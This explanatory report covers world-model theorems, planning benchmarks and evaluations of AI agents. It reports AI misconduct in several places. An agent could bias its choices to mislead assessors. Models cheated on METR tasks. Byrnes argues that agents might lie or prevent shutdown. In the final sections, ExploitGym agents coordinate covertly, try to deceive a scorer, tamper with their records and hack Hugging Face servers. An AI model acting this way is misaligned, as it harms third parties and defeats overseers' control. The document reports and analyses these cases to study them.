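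The agent has to push the door 10 times, returning to it after each attempt. Before it starts, it presses one of two buttons. The left button commits it to the door opening at most k times, and the right button to the door opening more than k times. It succeeds if the count matches its commitment. Since it can't influence how often the door opens, its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome.

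| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The assessor starts at k = 0 and raises it by one each time. A good agent presses the right button until k reaches 7, then switches to the left one. The switch comes at the median number of openings, so the estimate is 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

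The estimate is exact partly by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would narrow to about 0.01. A worse agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the definition allows the agent to choose the less likely outcome as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. The agent may then switch anywhere from 6 to 8, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65 and 0.38 is more than half of 0.62.

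Each push adds two steps to the goal (reaching the door and getting the required result), and the button adds one more overall, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The assessor completes the world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. If a robot has to be on the other side of a wall after a single move, it needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but not how likely either one is. The left door is the better choice whether the left and right doors' chances of opening are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no limit on any single transition probability. Whatever the agent chooses, its choices would also be perfect in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in such a world that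 probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful, but the procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 200, the average error was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error further, probably because the rest came from what the agents themselves had learned imperfectly. Even the most experienced agents had seen each combination of state and action only about 100 times on average.

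The researchers had built a world model into these agents, though the procedure had no access to it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one and plans with it. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model will acquire one. Richens and colleagues rely on the proof for that claim.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

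The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always know which state they are in. Few real systems meet these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that acts at random can hide knowledge or avoid acquiring it. If it tosses a coin to choose a button, it still does at least half as well as the best possible agent, but an observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ below one half. Under that condition, an observer can still estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, though with a larger error.

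The result for agents that can't see everything is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. The goals in the proof don't require skillful movement. An agent that wanders at random will keep coming to the door, and nothing penalizes it for taking a long time. It only has to get its first choice of button right. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail with a time penalty. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked alike wouldn't need to know the probabilities.

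Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. The "at most 7 openings in 10" goal combines a long list of possible sequences, but an assessor can instead offer a choice between two sequences. A perfect agent facing the same door would bet on three openings in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) over the door staying shut once (0.3), but not on four in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.24). From these two choices alone, the assessor can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

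*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces regret on every goal with average regret over a set of tests. This is closer to how developers measure real systems, which do well on most tasks and fail some completely. When k is 6, an agent that presses the wrong button one time in five has a regret of about 0.09 on that question. Low average regret therefore limits how often an agent can be wrong when one answer is clearly better. It barely limits errors on questions that are close to a coin toss, because mistakes there add almost no regret.

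The relaxed condition gives a weaker guarantee. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, longer goals can reduce the error toward zero for any δ below 1. In Nayebi's version for fully visible environments, part of the error bound depends only on average regret. If average regret is 0.1, the bound allows an average error of more than 0.1, however long the goals are.

Nayebi handles limited observation by defining the tests by what the agent will observe after a series of actions. Yes-or-no bets on such observations aren't enough to recover the agent's predictions, because even a perfect bet shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. The assessor has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different known odds and see where the agent switches, much as with the door. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the bound still allows a typical error of 0.15.

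Nayebi also proves that low enough average regret implies that an agent's memory distinguishes between histories that call for different bets. Suppose a guard sometimes locks a door, and the door looks the same either way. An agent that saw the guard lock it should expect it to open 10% of the time, and an agent that saw the guard unlock it should expect 90%. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, the agent has to bet the same way after both, and its average regret can't fall below 0.44. Lower regret would therefore show that its memory differs between them.

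An agent that does well on these bets must remember what the guard did, but it may ignore anything that no bet depends on. Nayebi also shows that the internal structure needed for low regret depends on the set of tests. For example, if the tests fall into separate groups, the agent must keep the information that each group depends on.

### From a world model to danger

These theorems undermine the common argument that a system will fail at long and varied tasks because its design has no world-model component. Such tasks may require a world model, and Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build explicit ones, as LeCun proposes. But the model their theorem guarantees can be implicit, so a system that succeeds at enough of these tasks has learned a world model even if its design doesn't include one.

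A system may also have knowledge that goes beyond what it has been seen to do. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, but the transition probabilities they reveal are enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how large models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. For an assessor, competence at harmless tasks can therefore be evidence that a system has the knowledge needed for harmful ones. It isn't evidence that the system can use that knowledge, because the assessor derived the model from the system's choices.

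An assessor may be able to recover a world model from a system's policy even if the system doesn't consult one. The theorem applies to the policy, whatever produces it, so it holds for a planner and for a lookup table large enough to copy the planner's choice for every goal and history. An assessor could extract the same world model from both. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. To show that an agent plans with its model, researchers need other evidence, such as the edits that changed the Sokoban network's plan. Even if an agent uses both a world model and search, the two may not be separate parts, as Alex Flint argued in a comment on Wentworth's post.

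So the theorems resolve only part of Garrabrant's question. His suggested architecture has a world model, a goal and a search, and the theorems establish only the world model, in the weak sense that the system contains the information.

The theorems can't establish that the agent has a goal because they assume it. The agent pursues whatever goal it is given from outside, then moves on to the next one it receives. It resembles the question-answering system in Christiano's objection to Soares, and nothing in the theorems implies that it would resist a change of instructions.

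The assumption also matters because Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans in domains that people don't understand. Suppose an agent knew that the door opens 70% of the time but wanted people to think the door was less reliable. It could press the left button from k = 4 onward, and the procedure would give a probability of about 0.4. This agent violates the regret condition, since its choice at k = 4 has a 5% chance of success and the alternative has 95%. But an assessor who doesn't already know the probability can't detect the violation from the choices alone, and would have to watch how often the door opens.

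Checking the regret condition is hard even with an honest agent, because regret compares the agent's success rate with the highest achievable rate. Researchers can calculate that maximum in a small artificial environment, but nobody knows it for tasks like negotiating with suppliers or running a research project, so nobody can calculate δ for an agent that does them.

Real systems also meet the condition on some tasks and not on others. For example, the Manhattan network that learned from shortest routes did almost perfectly on ordinary trips but badly on detours. Ordinary trips are one narrow kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to the network's success on them, and the network's incoherent map is not a counterexample. An assessor who saw only the ordinary trips and cited the theorem as proof of an accurate map would have been wrong.

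The theorem's assumptions about the environment exclude some of the situations that matter most for danger. It assumes the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. Even Sokoban breaks this assumption, because its boards can become unsolvable. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change, but closing a street or revoking a password changes what an action leads to.

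An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, from 2024, shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what influences what. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose a warning light and a jammed door always occur together. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the fault in the door turns on the light or the light's circuit jams the door. The difference matters only when someone disconnects the light, so success at any number of goals before then doesn't show that the agent knows which causes the other.

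## What a system's design has and has not predicted

The theorems start from what an agent achieves and infer what it must contain. Yann LeCun argues in the other direction, from how developers build language models to what those models can't do. He has made this argument for years while the models changed, so we can compare it with results.

### LeCun's argument and its two verdicts

LeCun won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems around world models. He therefore has a commercial stake in the argument, as do his opponents at the language-model companies.

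Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's argument that April that a system can't plan unless it can predict what would follow from an action it is considering. This requires a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. He argues that language models have no such model and that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, so they can't plan.

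LeCun supports the premise by comparing text with the physical world. According to The Decoder, he argues that predicting the next word works because a dictionary is finite, whereas nobody can list everything that might happen next in a street. He says researchers have tried for 20 years, without success, to make systems understand physics by training them to predict the pixels of video. He would train networks to predict an abstract summary of the next state instead. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes another of his complaints, that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response and so can't use more on a harder problem.

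LeCun has drawn opposite conclusions from the same premise. The Decoder reports that, in a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, he argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. At Brown University, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous."

The reassuring verdict is about dangerous agency and the worrying one is about accidents, so both can be true. A system that can't predict the consequences of its actions may cause harm by accident but is unlikely to carry out a harmful plan. However, the two verdicts support opposite decisions about release. If language models can predict consequences after all, the reassuring verdict loses its support, but there is still reason to worry, now about competent harm rather than accidents.

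The weak step in the argument is the inference from "nobody gave it a world model" to "it can't predict consequences." Zhu points out that choosing an action, predicting its result and working out which action caused a change can all be treated as questions about one joint distribution of actions and observations, so a single predictor can in principle answer all three. For example, if a glass rolls off a table in a story, a text predictor has to predict what happens next. If someone in the story wants to save the glass, it has to predict what that person does. How well a given model does these tasks has to be tested experimentally.

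### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The complaint about fixed computation can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, and each layer does many calculations side by side. A longer text therefore adds calculations within each layer but doesn't add layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this restricts what one pass can compute. They showed that if the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a constant-depth circuit can do whatever a single pass does. The circuit consists of simple gates, including majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Computer scientists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰.

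Many step-by-step problems probably lie outside this class, though the proofs depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. One is tracking the state of a finite-state machine, a device that changes state with each symbol it reads, as a turnstile does with each coin and each push. Another is deciding whether a network of one-way streets connects two places, which the map robot has to work out before it sets out. A fixed transformer may answer correctly in one pass for every small town, but probably no choice of weights would let it do so for towns of every size.

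Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel computation that makes transformers practical to train at large scale. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) with each pass through the network, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a model can compute.

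| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What transformers can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes following every finite-state machine |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory of about log n, which probably excludes finding out whether one-way streets connect two places |
| About n | Enough to follow any finite-state machine |
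| About n² | Enough to find out whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n |

Behind the table is a general result. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that transformers can solve by writing t tokens, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t tokens. The right side means that a computer can reproduce the transformer's work using about t + log n memory. Each token a transformer writes therefore adds roughly one step of computing time.

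In the proof, the transformer uses the text it generates as the machine's memory. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then searches its earlier tokens for the last symbol written there.

This proof concerns the best possible weights and doesn't show that training will find them. It also assumes small changes to the standard design and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may be too expensive in practice.

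*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on every transformer, however it was trained. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling.

The researchers tested this on a puzzle in which the model reads a list of reorderings of five objects and gives the result of doing them all in turn. There are 60 possible answers, and on long lists a constant-depth circuit can do no better than guess. Small transformers that learned to write down the running result solved lists of every length the researchers tried, up to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to 1 in 60. Transformers that never wrote steps solved only short lists, though extra layers let them handle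 somewhat longer ones.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of openly available reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the drop is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it exactly.

The architecture does support a firm prediction here. When a transformer solves a problem that needs many dependent steps, most of the work has to pass through the text it writes, so an inspector knows where to look, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the text is readable or honest. But the limit applies to a network that runs a fixed number of times. A deployed agent may run its network thousands of times on one job, keep notes and call other programs, and these theorems don't limit the whole system to shallow computation. LeCun's complaint is correct for a single token but not for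 a response whose length the model can vary.

### Planning tests from 2022 to 2026

If language models couldn't plan, they should have kept failing planning tests. For several years, the main evidence that they kept failing came from PlanBench, which researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading ones. The underlying problem is the same, so a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, but a system that relies on having read similar text should do much worse on the second.

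*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, but none solved as many as 5% of the disguised ones. This supported the researchers' view that such models retrieve approximate matches from their training text instead of reasoning.

o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 moves, it solved 23.6%. It often failed to recognize problems with no solution, and wrote out a full plan for 54% of them. A conventional planner solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

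More recent models have removed most of this gap. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 moves. They gave the language models no tools and checked every plan with a validation program. They also made a version of the problems in which random strings replaced all the names.

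| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Memory of similar problems may explain part of Gemini's score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains, including Sokoban, even under random names. In the four domains it never recognized, though, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with the original ones.

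The lead over the planners also varies by domain. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems in one domain, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 in another, where the best planner solved 34. The planners had one processor core and 30 minutes per problem, while the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners remain far ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

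PlanBench results now differ widely between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on four of the benchmark's problem sets. Working alone, Gemini-3-flash solved between 97% and 99% of each set, and GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%. The samples were small (50 problems, run three times), and a language model graded the results. Even so, someone who knew only that both were large language models could not have predicted which would score lower.

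La Malfa and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 translate the problems into a formal language and pass them to a conventional planner. The success rate rose to 90% on one set and 100% on the other three. The claim that "the model can't plan" was true of GPT-5.4 on many of these problems, but it was of little use for judging what the system could do once deployed.

Whether a model reasons before answering can matter more than its size. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) reports that on a set of planning problems in Bangla, three configurations that reasoned first scored between 80.3% and 98.7%, while none that answered directly scored above 30.9%. Seven of the direct-answering configurations would have scored higher by calling every problem impossible. One of the three high scorers was a model of 27 billion weights, which is evidence against using size or training compute to measure ability, as some laws do.

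### ARC-AGI-3

PlanBench describes each problem in full, so a model can't fail by misunderstanding how the world works. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. Players have to find out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. This comes close to testing the ability that LeCun says language models lack.

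Shortly before the release of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success on it would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. The results were at first consistent with this. The best language models scored below 1% in the launch results in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), although people can solve every game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

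Both results come from the same standard harness, the program that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Under this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness that preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely circulated comparison of this score with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the standard harness.

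OpenAI had already found a large effect of this kind without changing the network. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of its history. Under the standard harness, it had to work out each game afresh at every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support this result. The low scores came partly from the lack of memory between moves rather than an inability to model the world.

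In its notes, Astra recorded where objects were and how they interacted, using a compact notation it devised, then listed the moves it intended to make. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote game models, search programs and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it modeled the patrols and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

This is an explicit world model. It fits LeCun's definition because it takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. But the AI model wrote it during the task, so neither a description of the architecture nor an inspection of the weights beforehand would reveal it. To judge whether such a system plans, an assessor has to consider what the system can build while running.

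ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need many more moves than people to learn a game. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. The games are small, though, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### How much of the argument survives

A defender of LeCun can reply that the later successes belong to a different kind of system. LeCun and others had criticized networks that learned to continue text and then answered at once. Developers later added reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. Valmeekam and colleagues already made this distinction in 2024, when they called o1 a "Large Reasoning Model" and judged it fundamentally different from earlier language models.

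The record partly supports this reply. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 planning problems, and models that answered *BANGLAPLAN*'s questions directly did badly even in 2026. It was a good prediction that a transformer that answers immediately would be poor at long plans, and the theorems explain why answering immediately should be a handicap.

But the narrower claim doesn't cover the systems that developers release, which are the ones assessors have to judge. LeCun's lecture in April 2026 was about agents, not models that answer at once. Developers can change the training or attach a tool without replacing the network's basic design, so a forecast that holds only until they do so can't support a verdict of "harmless" for long. Judging by design is also difficult because OpenAI doesn't publish the full design of its models, so outsiders can't rule out that Astra contains some new component.

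His case is stronger for the physical world. At a 2026 conference, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video and pointed out that nobody has a domestic robot, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. Models also have room to improve on tests of planning from images. The best of 28 models in *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, answered 75.0% of questions about planning and reasoning in physical scenes. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests models on harder questions about which physical actions are possible and what they cause. Two large general models, Kimi K2.5 and Seed2.1 Pro, averaged between 33 and 40 points. Three smaller models specialized for robotics averaged between 32 and 39, so the weakness isn't limited to general-purpose models.

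LeCun's point about data also stands, with a qualification. A large language model may learn from 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar number of bytes, about 10¹⁴, mostly through the eyes, and has learned from this that objects fall and still exist when hidden. By this count the child learns from about as much data as the model but far less text, and learns things about the physical world that text conveys badly. Astra's use of few moves doesn't contradict this, since it started each new game with everything it had learned in training.

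These weaknesses limit where a system can do harm more than how much harm it can do. Breaking into a company's computers takes no physical skill, so a system that couldn't load a dishwasher might still be very good at it.

### Planners that nobody built

The clearest evidence on whether training can produce a planner inside a network comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The planning tests measure only what models achieve, and Astra's notes show only a written plan.

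In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban using only reward, with no model of the game and no search procedure. Its design did let it run several rounds of internal computation before each move. The network outperformed others with built-in structures meant to encourage planning. It also handled unfamiliar boards, and it solved more of them when given extra rounds of computation before its first move. Extra rounds would help a system that uses them to improve a plan, but not a lookup table.

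That evidence came from behavior, but Bush and colleagues later examined the activations of a network of this kind and found the routes of future pushes in them. To test whether the network used these routes, they set up boards where a box or the player could take a short route or a long one, and edited the activations so that the long route appeared as the plan. The network then usually took the long route. The edit would not have had this effect if the decoded plan were only a by-product and the decision were made elsewhere.

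They also found that these plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation, which connects the internal evidence with the behavior Guez and colleagues had observed. Without being programmed to do so, the network seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to revise them when they conflicted.

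Sokoban networks learn from reward, so they don't show whether learning to predict text can have a similar result. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. In one couplet, whose first line ended in "grab it," they found that a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had written the first word of the second line. A model that worked only one word ahead would start the second line without regard to the rhyme and select a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

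They then intervened, as Bush and colleagues had. When they suppressed "rabbit," the model wrote a line that ended in "habit." When they inserted "green," it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The inserted word changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, so the model was choosing those earlier words to fit the ending.

This is planning on a very small scale. The target was one word, a few words away, with no obstacles to reaching it. The researchers also traced the process through a simplified copy of the network, which can miss some of what the original does. We can't infer from a couplet that the same model would pursue a goal for a week. But the study does refute the common argument that a network can't look beyond the next word because it was trained to predict the next word.

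The two cases show that LeCun's premise still needs investigation, because some networks without a built-in planner have learned to plan and others haven't. We would expect this variation, given how different the Manhattan networks' maps were.

### Design as a reason for worry and for reassurance

People also argue from design about systems that nobody has built yet. Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI modeled on the brain might behave, agrees with LeCun that language models probably won't become the most powerful AI systems. He expects those systems instead to keep learning as they act, use a learned world model to predict the results of possible plans, and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. LeCun sees much of this design as the way to safer AI, but Byrnes finds it alarming.

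Byrnes bases his argument on where a system's behavior comes from. A language model gets most of its habits, including some human restraint, from imitating human writing. The design he expects would instead choose whatever actions its world model predicts will score best. If lying to its operators or preventing a shutdown would score better than honesty, it would do those things, unless someone had written a reward function that made them unattractive in every situation. He thinks nobody knows how to write one.

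In 2023 Byrnes applied this to LeCun's own proposed system, which would have built-in costs that it tries to keep low and a trainable part that learns to predict future costs. According to The Decoder, LeCun proposes to make such systems safe by giving them fixed goals and guardrails that prevent certain actions, much as evolution gave people social inhibitions. Byrnes replied that engineers don't know how to specify those inhibitions, and that the trainable part may learn something other than what the engineers intended.

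Two people can agree about a system's design and what it could do, yet disagree about whether it is dangerous, because they expect it to pursue different goals. Those goals would depend on its reward function and on what it learns. Byrnes's forecast cannot yet be checked against results, but part of it applies to current systems. If imitation is what makes language models relatively tame, each increase in reinforcement learning should weaken that reason for reassurance.

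Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI system can be made safe by how it is designed. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that produces theories to explain observations, and a second part that answers questions by weighting those theories by their probability. It would have no goals of its own and few means of acting. They proposed that it could guard an ordinary agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action would cause serious harm. A program would block the action if the estimate were too high.

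Bengio's proposal keeps a world model, which LeCun says language models lack, but leaves out the pursuit of goals. Bengio doesn't see understanding the world as the dangerous part. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which a world model is compatible with any goal or none.

A network designed without goals may still acquire them in training, just as a network designed without a planner learned to plan in Sokoban. Bengio and his colleagues recognize this problem and propose training the system toward the correct probabilities given the data. A preference for one outcome in the world would then show up as error, which further training would reduce. Someone would have to inspect a trained system to find out whether this works in a large network.

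A perfectly honest Scientist AI could also become part of an agent if a user wrote a program that repeatedly queried it for the next step toward some result and carried out the answers, as with Christiano's question-answering system. To judge the danger, an assessor would need to know what program calls the network, what that program does with the answers, and who can change the program.

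## What AI systems have been observed to do

An assessor who has to judge a network together with the program that calls it can run the whole system without settling the argument about its design. Such trials, and one trial that got out of control, provide the main evidence that some AI systems are already dangerous agents.

### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, sums up an agent's ability in a single figure called its time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits the curve

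P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the standard formula for capability again, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. When t equals h, P is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may need only minutes to do them, and the figure doesn't tell us how long it can work unattended.

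In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, it had estimated that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard the estimates as robust. To see how scoring can make such a difference, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon shorter than 40 hours. Leaving those runs out gives a rate of 50% (three of six) and a horizon of 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives a rate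 of 70% and a horizon longer than 40 hours.

How to count cheating depends on what we want to know. An employer who needs the work done should count it as a failure. Someone worried about agents that get results by forbidden means will be more interested in the cheating, but finding a hole in a scoring program is a different skill from doing a week's engineering, so the highest figure doesn't measure that risk either. The record of what the model did is the same in all three cases, and someone still has to decide how to classify it.

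METR (2025) concluded that when earlier models cheated, they usually knew that users didn't want them to, rather than misunderstanding the task. METR based this conclusion on the models' written reasoning and couldn't have reached it from their scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a more obviously dangerous ability, attacking computer networks. It built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. Long attacks are difficult because errors accumulate. An agent that got each step right 96% of the time and couldn't retry would finish only about 27% of its attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company's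 network.

AISI had told the model to attack, so its test measures capability and doesn't show whether the model would attack a network without being asked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent is given a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other.

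OpenAI later invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent worked out that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use couldn't reveal the flag. It found it could leave short notes in a software store that all the agents used, and left one asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

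The agents soon discovered how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, and most could have submitted a calculated flag and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a program. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the imagined scorer, by replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with their own records or interfering with the scoring itself. One agent with a large budget gave the others hundreds of assignments.

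Some agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of information about how the scorer worked. They got into its systems by using login credentials that its users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the company's software. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

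This was dangerous agency as defined at the start. But that definition refers to a system's access, and the agents obtained most of their access as they worked. An assessor who had listed the tools OpenAI gave them would therefore have badly underestimated what they could reach.

OpenAI's staff had already seen part of this behavior. Agents in training had left each other notes since May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

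### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the break-in as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task in the intended way. It says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR agrees that they were trying to cheat but thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not steal answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

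The downloads from Hugging Face alone can't show which of these accounts is right, since an agent would search the same private datasets for either purpose. METR relied on the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. Other stated reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks, credentials or computing infrastructure. So OpenAI's account fits some of the agents, but METR's fits more.

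The difference affects what we should expect next time. If an agent acts only to get an answer, it should stop once it has one, and a developer can protect other companies by keeping the answers off the internet. But these agents had the flags within hours and continued for days.

The transcripts also show why so many agents joined. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought the results would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers." OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it suspects that this habit carried over to the message board.

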